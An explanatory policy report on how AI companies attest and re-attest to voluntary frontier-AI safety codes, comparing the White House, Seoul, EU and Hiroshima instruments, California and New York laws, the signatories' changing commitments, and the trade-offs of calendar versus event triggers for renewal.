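# Periodic re-attestation to voluntary AI safety commitments, and what it proves

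## What does it mean to attest to a voluntary AI safety code?

A voluntary AI safety code is a list of safety commitments that AI companies can sign but are not legally required to. The codes mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and the severe harm these models could cause or help people cause, for example through biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union, and the United Kingdom together with South Korea have put forward such codes. A company that signs one makes a public promise, and may later declare that it has kept it. When the text changes or a set period ends, the company may be asked to sign or declare again. None of these steps necessarily involves an outside check on whether the company's conduct matches its words.

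Companies also write their own safety frameworks, which state how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A company can rewrite its framework whenever its leadership decides to, whereas all signatories of a code share the same wording and no single signatory can change it for the rest.

The commitments that 16 companies accepted around an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 combine the two kinds of text. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains the full wording. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set out the thresholds at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable. Governments could offer input "as appropriate", but each company set its own thresholds. Two companies could therefore both honour the code while accepting quite different levels of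 risk.

### Promise, compliance statement, renewal

An attestation is a formal statement, made by someone with authority to bind the company, that the company accepts or meets stated commitments. A researcher's social media post does not qualify, because it does not commit the employer. The European Commission wants someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive, to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code).

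"Accepts or meets" covers two different acts. A company that accepts a commitment makes a promise, and its conduct can be checked against that promise only after it signs. A company that claims to meet a commitment makes a compliance statement, a claim about what it has done or is doing now. That claim is already true or false when the company makes it, and the company's own records should show which. Re-attestation repeats either act because a set period has passed or because the text or the facts have changed.

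An invented example shows how much these acts can differ. In January, a developer called Larkfield signs a code that contains the sentence "We will test each new model for dangerous capabilities before we release it." Larkfield releases three models that year and tests the first two before release. It releases the third in October, a week before a rival's launch, with the tests half done. Staff finish the tests two weeks later and find nothing alarming.

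In December, Larkfield publishes a compliance statement: "We tested every model that we released this year." The statement is true, but it omits when the tests took place. Larkfield had promised to test each model before release, and it broke that promise in October by releasing a model it had not yet tested. Its name has stayed on the list of signatories throughout.

The next January the drafters extend the code to major updates of existing models and invite everyone to sign again. Larkfield signs, making a new and wider promise. Its signature doesn't show what it did in October, because a company that had tested all three models on time would have signed the same form. Larkfield could also reissue its December statement a year later. The value of that second statement would depend on whether someone at Larkfield had gone through the new year's test records or only changed the date.

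A company can also keep its commitment without attesting to it. Suppose a competitor tests every model on time but publishes nothing about the tests, and declines to sign the revised code because its lawyers dislike the clause on updates. Its public record would look worse than Larkfield's even though it has kept its promise better.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed a set of commitments with the US government, using only the companies' own publications. A score of zero meant they had found no public document good enough to show that a company had done what it promised. They accept that such a company may have kept its word without publishing evidence, since only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly.

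Those commitments also gave no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. A company drafting a compliance statement faces the same gap. If nobody has settled what counts as a test, or as a new model, the company can sincerely write "we tested each new model" and still tell the reader very little.

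The scope of the White House commitments also changed. Where the July 2023 text mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market. When a second group of companies signed that September, Wang and colleagues note, the White House described the scope as models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. If a company was some way behind the leaders, its strongest model yet could fall outside the July wording but be covered by the September wording. The claim "We keep the White House commitments" is therefore incomplete unless the company specifies which wording it means.

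### Who can vouch for the claim

In the simplest case, a company makes a self-attestation, which rests on its own word with no outside check. Larkfield's December statement is an example. A self-attestation can be careful and honest, and Larkfield's staff know more about its tests than anyone else does. But the people reporting the results also stand to lose if the results are bad. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that developers usually run their own evaluations and publish their own assessments, which can make each developer both the creator and the primary assessor of its technology.

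A customer or business partner can also vouch for the claim. A hospital group that wants to build on Larkfield's model might ask for the October test report before it signs a contract, and would then learn that the report is dated two weeks after the release. This is a real check by someone with something to lose, but it is narrow. The hospital group has little reason to ask about the other two models, and may well keep what it learns to itself.

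The remaining possibility is an independent audit, in which an outside body with no stake in the answer examines whether a company meets a stated standard and reports its conclusion. Audits are easy to confuse with outside testing of a model, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Even excellent outside testing of one model doesn't show whether the company tested the next. An auditor of Larkfield's promise would instead study the company: which models it released, when each test ended, and whether anyone had the power to hold back the October launch.

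The early codes are much clearer about testing than about auditing. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies committed to internal and external red-teaming, and to drawing on independent experts for major releases. But Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Seoul signatories went a little further and agreed to explain "how, if at all" outside actors take part in assessing a company's adherence to its own safety framework. That wording apparently allows a company to meet the commitment by explaining that no outsider takes part.

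### The main instruments, 2023 to 2026

Four voluntary codes matter most for what follows.

- July 2023: Seven US companies, among them Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted eight White House commitments on safety, security and trust, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024.
- May 2024: The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that further organisations had signed by February 2025.
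- July 2025: The EU Code appeared on 10 July, as a text that developers of general-purpose models may sign and then use to demonstrate that they comply with certain duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.
- September 2026: President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI), a voluntary text that, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, combines internal controls with outside audits and oversight by company boards.

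These codes differ in what they require of a company once it has signed. The 2023 commitments require the least. Companies promised to publish a report with every significant new model in scope, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the safety evaluations they had run, but no clause requires them to report on whether they are keeping the eight commitments. The text also sets no renewal date, because the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues call the lack of any mechanism for monitoring implementation a key design flaw. They suggest that companies making such commitments in future could publish a report after six months on what they have done about each one.

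Companies that signed the Seoul text promised to be transparent about how they implement the commitments and to publish updates, with reasons, whenever their approach changes. The text sets a deadline only for the first publication of a safety framework, and it prescribes no form or schedule for later reports. Companies may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit. They therefore largely decide when to report and what to include.

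When a company signs the EU Code, the European Commission intends to focus its enforcement on monitoring whether the company adheres to it, so an outside authority is involved from the start. The Commission's AI Office will also review the code at least every two years, and signatories will be invited to sign any updated version. This gives them a regular occasion for re-attestation, which the 2023 commitments lacked.

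The Accord also requires reports, but of a different kind. According to the passages in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the teams that run a company's controls and the auditors who examine them report to an independent committee of the company's board. The reporting clause names no recipient outside the company. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the first dates, which the White House announced after meeting with the signatories on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and will aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. That review could produce a full compliance statement, a claim about what the company has done that is backed by an outsider's findings, but people outside the boardroom might not get to read it.

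Companies have therefore signed commitments that last for years, in a field where models and rules change within months. How does a company renew a commitment after its text or the facts have changed, and who makes sure it does? When a company attests again, how much more reason does an outsider have to believe it is keeping the commitment?

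## What happens to a signature when the code is revised?

Of the four main codes, the EU Code has the most detailed rules on signing and leaving, and it appears to be the only one whose sponsor has promised to invite signatories to sign again after a revision. However, the European Commission has not explained what status a company's old signature would have if the company ignored the invitation but did not withdraw its signature.

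### Signing by chapter

Any company that provides a general-purpose AI model, or may do so in future, can sign the EU Code at any time by sending a form to the AI Office. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to duties in Article 53 of the AI Act, which apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to duties in Article 55, which apply only to providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

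A company can leave out a chapter when it signs the code. The legal duties behind that chapter still apply, but the company loses the easier way of showing that it meets them. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act on transparency and copyright. The Commission describes opt-outs only for whole chapters, so a company that dislikes a single measure apparently has to accept it or give up the whole chapter.

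Those benefits mostly concern proof, because a signatory can point to the code. According to the European Commission, a company that has not signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with those in the code. The AI Office may also send it more requests for information and for access to evaluate its models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

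The European Commission also promised that during the first year of the rules, which ended on 2 August 2026, it would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, not as having broken its commitments. This fits the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which describes a signature as a signal of a company's "intent to adhere". A company could therefore receive the benefits of signing in August 2025 while still working out how to meet its commitments.

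### Revision and withdrawal

The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review would be due by July 2027 if the two years run from the code's publication. A review need not lead to a new text, but the AI Office may facilitate a formal update in response to developments in the technology, changes in the risks, or lessons from applying the Act. A signatory can withdraw at any time, without waiting for a new text.

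The European Commission explains withdrawal from the EU Code in one sentence. It gives more detail for a sister code on labelling AI-generated content, which appeared in June 2026. According to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a company leaves that code by sending a letter from an executive at the same level as the one who signed, and it then loses the benefits. The letter makes accidental withdrawal unlikely and gives the AI Office a dated record of the decision. The Commission's answers on the EU Code do not mention a letter or specify what a company loses by leaving.

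The Commission's answers also don't cover a company that does nothing when the code is revised. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, signed the EU Code in August 2025, and a revised code in 2027 adds a duty to test major updates of existing models. Larkfield is invited to sign the new text, but it neither signs nor withdraws from the old one. It presumably has no commitment to test updates, since the Commission invites signatories to accept a new text and does not treat silence as consent. It presumably also remains a signatory of the 2025 text, since withdrawal is the only way to end a signature that the Commission's answers mention.

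But the benefits also depend on official approval, since companies could rely on the code only after the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, had assessed it as adequate. If they approved the revised text and stopped accepting the 2025 one, Larkfield would still be a signatory, but its signature would no longer help it prove anything. If the old text kept its standing, Larkfield could keep following weaker rules while its rivals did more work for the same benefit. The Commission could settle this by announcing, with any revision, a date on which the old text loses its standing.

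A signature could also lose its value even if the code isn't revised. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a bridge until the EU adopts harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Once those standards exist, companies may care much less about the code, whichever version they have signed.

Nobody has had to apply these rules yet, because the European Commission does not appear to have begun a revision as of early December 2026. Its general questions and answers about the code, last updated on 20 July 2026, still described updates as a future step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, covered that month's meetings of the AI Board and the Act's advisory forum but did not mention a revision.

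The list of signatories has still changed. On 1 August 2025 there were some 26, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission listed 28 companies plus xAI in April 2026, and 21 plus xAI that September. Between those two lists, eight names disappeared, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, was added. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on both.

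The Commission gave no reason with either list. The eight companies may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have concluded that they never made general-purpose models. An outsider cannot tell from the lists which of these happened, and the lists give no dates of signing or leaving.

### New readings of the same text

The commitments a company makes by signing can also change while the text stays the same. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make application of the code consistent. The AI Office may also issue its own guidance.

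The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt partly with Measure 3.5 of the safety and security chapter, which concerns monitoring a model after release. According to Digital Magazin, a German outlet, the AI Office explained that this monitoring can include analysis of how people use a model, and that the results feed into the company's assessment of systemic risk. If the AI Office holds companies to that reading, a company that tests a model carefully before release will still have to monitor it afterwards.

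The AI Office also took a narrow view of marginal-risk clauses, which let a company release a riskier model than it otherwise would because competitors already offer comparably unsafe ones. The AI Office would accept this only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. It had not yet presented a final method for judging whether a competitor's model is as unsafe as a company claims.

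It is not clear how firm these readings are. Digital Magazin presents them as requirements that companies must now meet. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports only that the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could support monitoring and complement tests before release. This milder account is probably safer to rely on. Even so, companies have good reason to follow a reading that the AI Office favours, because the AI Office also monitors whether they adhere to the code. A company that signed in August 2025 believing that Measure 3.5 required little of it may now have to do considerably more under the same signature. It can argue its case in the Taskforce or withdraw, but nobody will ask it to sign again.

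Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, has had a more thorough treatment. Its first measure requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these terms using their ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the commitment, and it includes a detailed checklist for companies. The study makes recommendations and does not amend the code. But if the AI Office began using the checklist to monitor signatories, they would have to measure themselves against a document that did not exist when most of them signed.

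There is a good practical argument for clarifying the code through meeting reports and guidance instead of revising it. The original code took about a year to draft and involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, whereas the AI Office published its report on the July Taskforce meeting within three weeks. In a field that changes this fast, reopening the whole text over each unclear phrase would be odd. The drawback is that an outsider who wants to know what a company has promised must now read the code together with a growing number of these documents, and still won't know whether the company agrees with them.

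### How platforms re-signed the disinformation code

The EU has already had large technology companies renew their commitment to a voluntary code, though on disinformation rather than AI. The Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 for online platforms, advertisers and others, and a stronger version took effect in 2022. That version had 44 commitments and 128 more detailed measures, and each company could choose which measures to sign up to. Agence Europe notes that X, formerly Twitter, left the code in 2023.

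In 2024 the Commission began converting the text into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the conversion on 13 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July.

This gave the commitments legal consequences for the largest platforms. Independent auditors would check every year whether each platform kept its commitments, and a platform with a negative finding would have one month to address the auditors' recommendations. A platform could still decline a measure, but it would have to show that its alternative dealt with the risk at least as well. Anticipating these requirements, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok reviewed their old subscriptions and filed new ones, which the Commission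 published on 22 January 2025.

All four companies stayed in the code but made far fewer commitments. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the subscriptions for each of the companies' 11 services. Its figures add up to 845 subscriptions before the revision and 581 after, a fall of 31%, counting a measure once for every service that subscribes to it.

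| Company | Services | Subscriptions in 2022 | Subscriptions in 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Bing Search, LinkedIn, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Google Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| All four | 11 services | 845 | 581 | −31% |

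The platforms made their deepest cuts in subscriptions to measures on disinformation itself. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), an earlier count with a slightly different total, found that subscriptions fell from 73 to 26 for measures on fact-checking, from 105 to 47 for political advertising, and from 82 to 39 for support for researchers. Subscriptions to measures on the code's permanent task-force, which is part of its administration, fell only from 66 to 63. The list of signatories stayed the same, so it did not show these cuts.

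The companies gave reasons for many of the cuts.

- LinkedIn left all the fact-checking measures because they were "not proportionate" to its risk profile.
- Google said that the fact-checking measures were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for YouTube and Search to reduce the risk. It added that users had other ways to assess accuracy, without naming them in the document.
- Google Advertising and TikTok dropped every measure on political advertising because they did not allow political ads, or soon would not. TikTok said that it would still try to publish figures on enforcement.
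- LinkedIn dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and terms that it considered too vague.

Some of these reasons are weak. In its own risk assessment of August 2024, LinkedIn had rated election misinformation and related risks as likely and critical, for an overall risk of "high", and had listed work with outside fact-checkers among its ways of reducing that risk. A ban on political ads still needs enforcing, and Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. The complaint about vague terms is more understandable, because a company facing an audit needs to know what would count as a failure. But the code paired its commitments with specific indicators, such as how many times users saw a media literacy tool, and these are arguably easier to audit than the DSA's general duties.

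Democracy Reporting International has signed the code and campaigns for it, so it is not a neutral judge of these reasons. Its count also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a promise to pay fact-checkers. Neither point changes the main finding, which comes from the companies' own documents.

The timing of the cuts suggests that the platforms reduced their promises because auditors were about to check them, as does LinkedIn's remark about auditing. Microsoft Advertising dropped a measure that allowed third-party audits of its reports and its enforcement of ad policies. WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle fall outside the DSA, cut their subscriptions by only 9%, although they had few to begin with. But Facebook and Instagram, which fall under the DSA, cut theirs by only about 15%. Politics may also have played a part. Meta had announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end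 fact-checking in the United States, and a new US administration was about to take office. The prospect of audits was probably one of several causes, and these figures can't show how much it contributed.

Even the renewed promises came with conditions. TikTok kept some fact-checking measures only "on the condition that other signatories providing similar services do likewise". Meta kept most of its own but wrote that it would keep them "under review" as its practices changed. TikTok's commitment to those measures therefore depends partly on Meta, and TikTok will probably follow if Meta leaves.

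The Commission had little power to prevent any of this. An EU official conceded that if Meta wanted to withdraw, "we cannot force them to stay" (Daily Tribune, 2025). The official also stressed that signing the code did not give a platform a "presumption of innocence".

A revision of the EU Code on AI would probably go differently, because companies sign it by chapter. A developer could not drop a third of its promises and still sign the same chapters. If it objected to one or two measures, it might leave the whole chapter, or sign it with no intention of keeping them. Outsiders would then learn less about which measures it objected to than they did in LinkedIn's case.

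### Three default rules

Whoever runs a code has to decide what happens to companies that do not respond to a revision. Suppose ten companies have signed a code, and the drafters add a duty to test major updates. Six companies have read the new text and will follow it, two have read it and will not, and two have not read it. Assume for now that a company responds only if doing nothing would remove it from the list of signatories or bind it to a duty it rejects.

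Under a carry-over rule, old signatures stay valid without any action from the companies, so all ten names remain. An outsider who picks one of the names at random has a 60% chance of picking a company that accepts the new duty.

Under a lapse rule, each signature expires on a set date unless the company signs the revised code. Suppose six of ten signatories sign, two refuse and two forget. Every company still on the list has accepted the duty added in the revision, but an outsider can't tell which of the four missing companies refused and which forgot. Those four companies' old promises to test new models have also lapsed, though the two that refused may have been willing to continue testing.

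Under an objection rule, the old signature extends to the new text unless the company objects by a set date. A company that objects leaves the list. The two refusers object, so outsiders learn who they are. Of the eight companies that remain, six (75%) accept the new duty, and the two that never opened the email now formally have a duty that nobody there has read.

| Rule | Names left on the list | Share that accept the new duty | What stays hidden |
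| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry-over | 10 | 60% | Which companies accept it |
| Lapse | 6 | 100% | Which absent companies refused and which forgot |
| Objection | 8 | 75% | Which silent companies have read it |

The lapse rule gives the most information about the companies on the list, and the carry-over rule keeps the most signatories. The lapse and objection rules would produce the same list if every company read the emails about revisions, so the choice between them matters most for small signatories without a compliance department, and less for companies such as Google or OpenAI.

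A company may also sign a text it does not intend to follow, because signing brings benefits. If one of the two refusers does this under the lapse rule, the list has seven names, and six of those companies (86%) accept the duty. If the same company stays silent under the objection rule, the list has nine names, and six (67%) accept it. The lapse rule still produces the higher share, but readers can no longer rely on the list to tell whether any particular company accepts the duty.

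The 2023 White House commitments have no renewal date, so they work like the carry-over rule. The 2026 Accord may too, since the milestones CNA reported include no renewal date. The EU Code seems to combine carry-over for the old text with a fresh signature for the new one. This could work better than any of the three simple rules if the Commission listed which version each company signed and when. In the example, outsiders would see six companies listed under the new text and four under the old one, and the code would keep all ten of the original promises. But the six would have little reason to sign if the old text still brought the same benefits as the new one.

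## How often should a company attest again, and what should trigger it?

If companies attested again only when a code was revised, the signatories of the EU Code might do so once every two years. Between revisions, a company may release several models and rewrite its own safety framework more than once. The rules that require companies to review their frameworks therefore call for more frequent reviews.

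### The EU Code's timetable

The EU Code sets separate timetables for a company's safety framework and its reports on individual models. Both are in the safety and security chapter, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy kept by one of the code's vice-chairs.

A signatory must assess its framework at least every twelve months after it places a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the signatory's adherence to it. Examples include a serious incident or near miss, safeguards that have become less effective, and new model capabilities.

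The assessment is close to a full compliance statement. It covers whether the framework suits the models the company expects to have over the next twelve months, and whether the company has followed it. The company must record every instance of non-adherence since the last assessment, with the reasons, and plan a remedy if the problem could recur.

Whenever the company updates the framework, it must add a changelog explaining how and why, with a version number and a date. It must give the AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. The measure that sets this deadline covers the framework and its updates but does not mention the assessment. A company that finds breaches but leaves its framework unchanged apparently has nothing to deliver under that measure, although the AI Office could still ask for information.

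The timetable for model reports is tighter.

- The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late, if it sends an interim report without delay.
- If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for the model's safety, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before it makes the changed model available.
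- For its most capable models, a company must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.
- The AI Office must have access to any updated report within five business days of the company confirming it.

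Each report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for the model's safety would no longer hold, and the company must update the report if one of them arises. Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, argues that its model is safe because users cannot train away its refusals, and lists successful retraining as a condition. If a researcher later removes the refusals this way, Larkfield can't easily claim that the finding is immaterial, because it agreed that such a finding would matter before it had a reason to play it down.

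METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has outlined a framework that a company can start from. It is based partly on the code and has a section on what triggers an assessment, what the assessment contains and how to keep the changelog.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it if they have annual revenues above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 operations.

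Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification", so the company initially decides whether the 30 days have started. But it must describe in its framework any criteria that trigger an update, so outsiders can hold it to those criteria.

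The section also doesn't require the company to publish anything about its yearly review if it decides that no update is needed. An outsider who finds the same framework online two years in a row therefore can't tell whether the company reviewed it carefully or forgot to review it.

SB 53 also requires a report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. This is the nearest thing in the law to a recurring compliance statement, but it is required only when the company releases a new or substantially modified model. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

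The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats California's rules on the yearly review and the 30-day deadline almost word for word. It also requires a disclosure statement, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes has no parallel in California. A large developer must renew this statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and a state office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

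This renewal rule is well designed, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The rule will keep New York's record of those details current, but it sets no expiry date for the developer's account of its safety practices.

### Who reported again under the Hiroshima process

The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, under the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the code's reporting framework. Organisations answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers.

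The first reports, published in April 2025, came from 19 organisations. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* encouraged them to update their reports annually. Six more organisations reported before the end of the year, bringing the first round to the 25 reports cited in OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A simpler form followed in May 2026, and organisations were again invited, but not required, to update every year.

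By 19 November 2026, the OECD's public list showed 35 reports from that year. Sixteen of the 25 first-round reporters (64%) had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and an unnamed American entry that is apparently Google. The other nine had no 2026 report on the list, although one, TELUS Digital, may consider itself covered by its parent company's. Five of the nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had pledged to complete the new form, according to the OECD (2026).

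A rate of 64% is respectable for an invitation with no penalty attached. But the companies in the first round had volunteered, so they were presumably keener than most, and more than a third of them still did not attest again within the year.

The renewals also took a long time to appear. Anthropic and OpenAI each have reports dated 15 April 2025 and 2 October 2026, more than 17 months apart. Of the 35 reports from 2026, 31 carry that October date, so it is probably the date the OECD published a batch, not the date each company finished writing. If so, anyone who looked up either company in September 2026 would have found answers from spring 2025.

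| Text | On a fixed schedule | After an event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | Framework assessment every 12 months; report on the most capable models every 6 months | Earlier assessment if something materially undermines the framework; updated text to the AI Office within 5 business days |
| SB 53 | Framework review every year; summary of internal-use risk every 3 months | Modified framework and justification within 30 days; report with each new model |
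| RAISE Act (from 2027) | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement every 2 years | As SB 53, plus a new disclosure statement if its contents change materially |
| Hiroshima reports | Yearly update, by invitation | None specified |

### What each kind of trigger misses

A calendar trigger requires a company to attest on set dates, whether or not anything has happened. Nobody has to judge whether an event was important enough to require a new attestation, and outsiders can see when the company misses a date. But an attestation can become outdated before the next one is due. If a company attests every December and weakens its testing in January, its outdated statement stays in circulation for eleven months. Because the company knows the dates in advance, it could also delay an awkward change until just after it signs.

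An event trigger avoids the wait for the next scheduled attestation, but someone at the company has to notice the event and decide that it counts. If the company says nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether nothing changed or the company failed to declare a change. The common triggers also miss some changes.

- A new model prompts a statement at release. It does not catch a company that loosens the safeguards on a model already in use, or that uses a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.
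- A crossed threshold is directly relevant to risk, but a company that tests its models rarely will record fewer crossings.
- An incident provides hard evidence that something is wrong. It may also come too late, and the company has to detect it first.
- A revised text is easy to date. It reveals nothing about a company that keeps its wording and changes its conduct.

A slow decline sets off none of the four triggers. Suppose Larkfield's testing team loses one person every few months, and each round of tests is slightly shorter than the last. No single departure would count as a material change, yet after two years the company could be doing half the testing it once described. A yearly review is more likely to find this, provided the reviewer compares the current tests with those from two years earlier as well as last year's.

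### How long an attestation stays current

The choice between triggers can be put into numbers. Call an attestation stale from the first material change after the company makes it until the company attests again. Suppose material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, and the company attests every T years. The chance that nothing has changed by time t after an attestation is e^(−rt). With two changes a year, that chance is 37% after six months and 14% after twelve. Averaging the chance of at least one change over the whole cycle gives the expected share of time for which the attestation is stale:

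1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

With r = 2, an attestation renewed every two years is stale about 75% of the time. Yearly renewal lowers this to 57%, and quarterly renewal to 21%.

Now suppose the company attests again 30 days after each change, and the new statement covers everything up to that day. The attestation stays current until the next change, which comes six months later on average, and is then stale for 30 days. It is therefore stale for 30 days out of about 212, or 14% of the time.

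| Renewal rule | r = 0.5 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every two years | 37% | 75% | 90% |
| Every year | 21% | 57% | 80% |
| Every quarter | 6% | 21% | 43% |
| 30 days after a change | 4% | 14% | 29% |

The rate of two material changes a year is only illustrative. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced how often twelve developers revised their frameworks, which gives a rough guide to the real rate. Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI had each published two labelled versions, which means one revision each. At the other extreme, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes alongside its main safety policy, had four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Three revisions in about seven months is roughly five a year. New models and weakened safeguards can also be material changes, so the true rate is probably higher than the revision rate.

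The formula assumes that changes are independent and equally likely at any time. In practice they probably cluster around product launches, which lowers the figures for a given number of changes, because several changes in the same week make an attestation stale only once. A company that schedules its changes for just after each signing date raises the figures. Staleness measures only how often a reader sees an attestation that predates a change. A stale attestation may still be true, because a company can change its testing and keep its promise.

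The last row of the table rests on the most doubtful assumption, that the company recognises every material change. If the company misses half of them and accounts for them only when a later change prompts a new statement, the stale share at r = 2 rises from 14% to 54%, about as bad as yearly renewal with no event trigger. If it misses one change in five, the stale share is 29%.

For the company that misses half its changes, adding a yearly review to the event trigger lowers the stale share considerably, to about 34%. This is a good reason to combine the two triggers, as the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all do. It also suggests that defining a material change clearly may help more than scheduling reviews more often.

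### Why not attest every month?

Monthly renewal would cut the stale share to about 8% in the example but require twelve attestations a year. For each careful attestation, a company has to collect test records from several teams, check them against the text, and have a senior person read the result. The EU Code exempts unchanged models from the six-monthly report and lets smaller companies give less detail, apparently to limit this burden. The OECD simplified its form partly to attract smaller organisations.

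By this measure, event triggers require few attestations. When r = 2, the 30-day rule requires fewer than two a year. A company that relied on the calendar alone would have to attest about every eight weeks to do as well.

Frequent statements can also become routine. With two material changes a year, a quarter passes without one 61% of the time. An officer who signs four statements a year will usually sign one that matches the last, and may stop asking for the test records. The company would then keep issuing newly dated statements without anyone there checking that the contents were current. A short form confirming that nothing has changed makes this worse if the officer can complete it without looking at evidence.

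The effect on candour is harder to measure. Suppose Larkfield discovers in the last week of a quarter that one set of tests was faulty. A yearly schedule would probably give it time to investigate and describe the fault properly, but on a quarterly schedule it must write something before it understands what went wrong, and its lawyers will prefer a vague sentence to a specific one that may prove mistaken. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. These laws should discourage lying, but a company can also reduce its legal risk by saying less.

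The EU Code sensibly lets a company report a serious incident before it has all the facts. The company sends a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and notes which facts are missing. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies could handle known failures in an attestation the same way, by disclosing each failure on time and explaining it when they can.

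### What the signed statement has to contain

A yearly attestation achieves little if the company can satisfy it with a sentence such as "Larkfield remains committed to testing its models." Larkfield's head of safety could instead sign a statement like this: "From 1 January to 31 December 2026, Larkfield released three models. It completed the required tests before release for two of them, and two weeks after release for the third." Larkfield could publish either statement on the same day each year, but only the second describes what the company did during the year.

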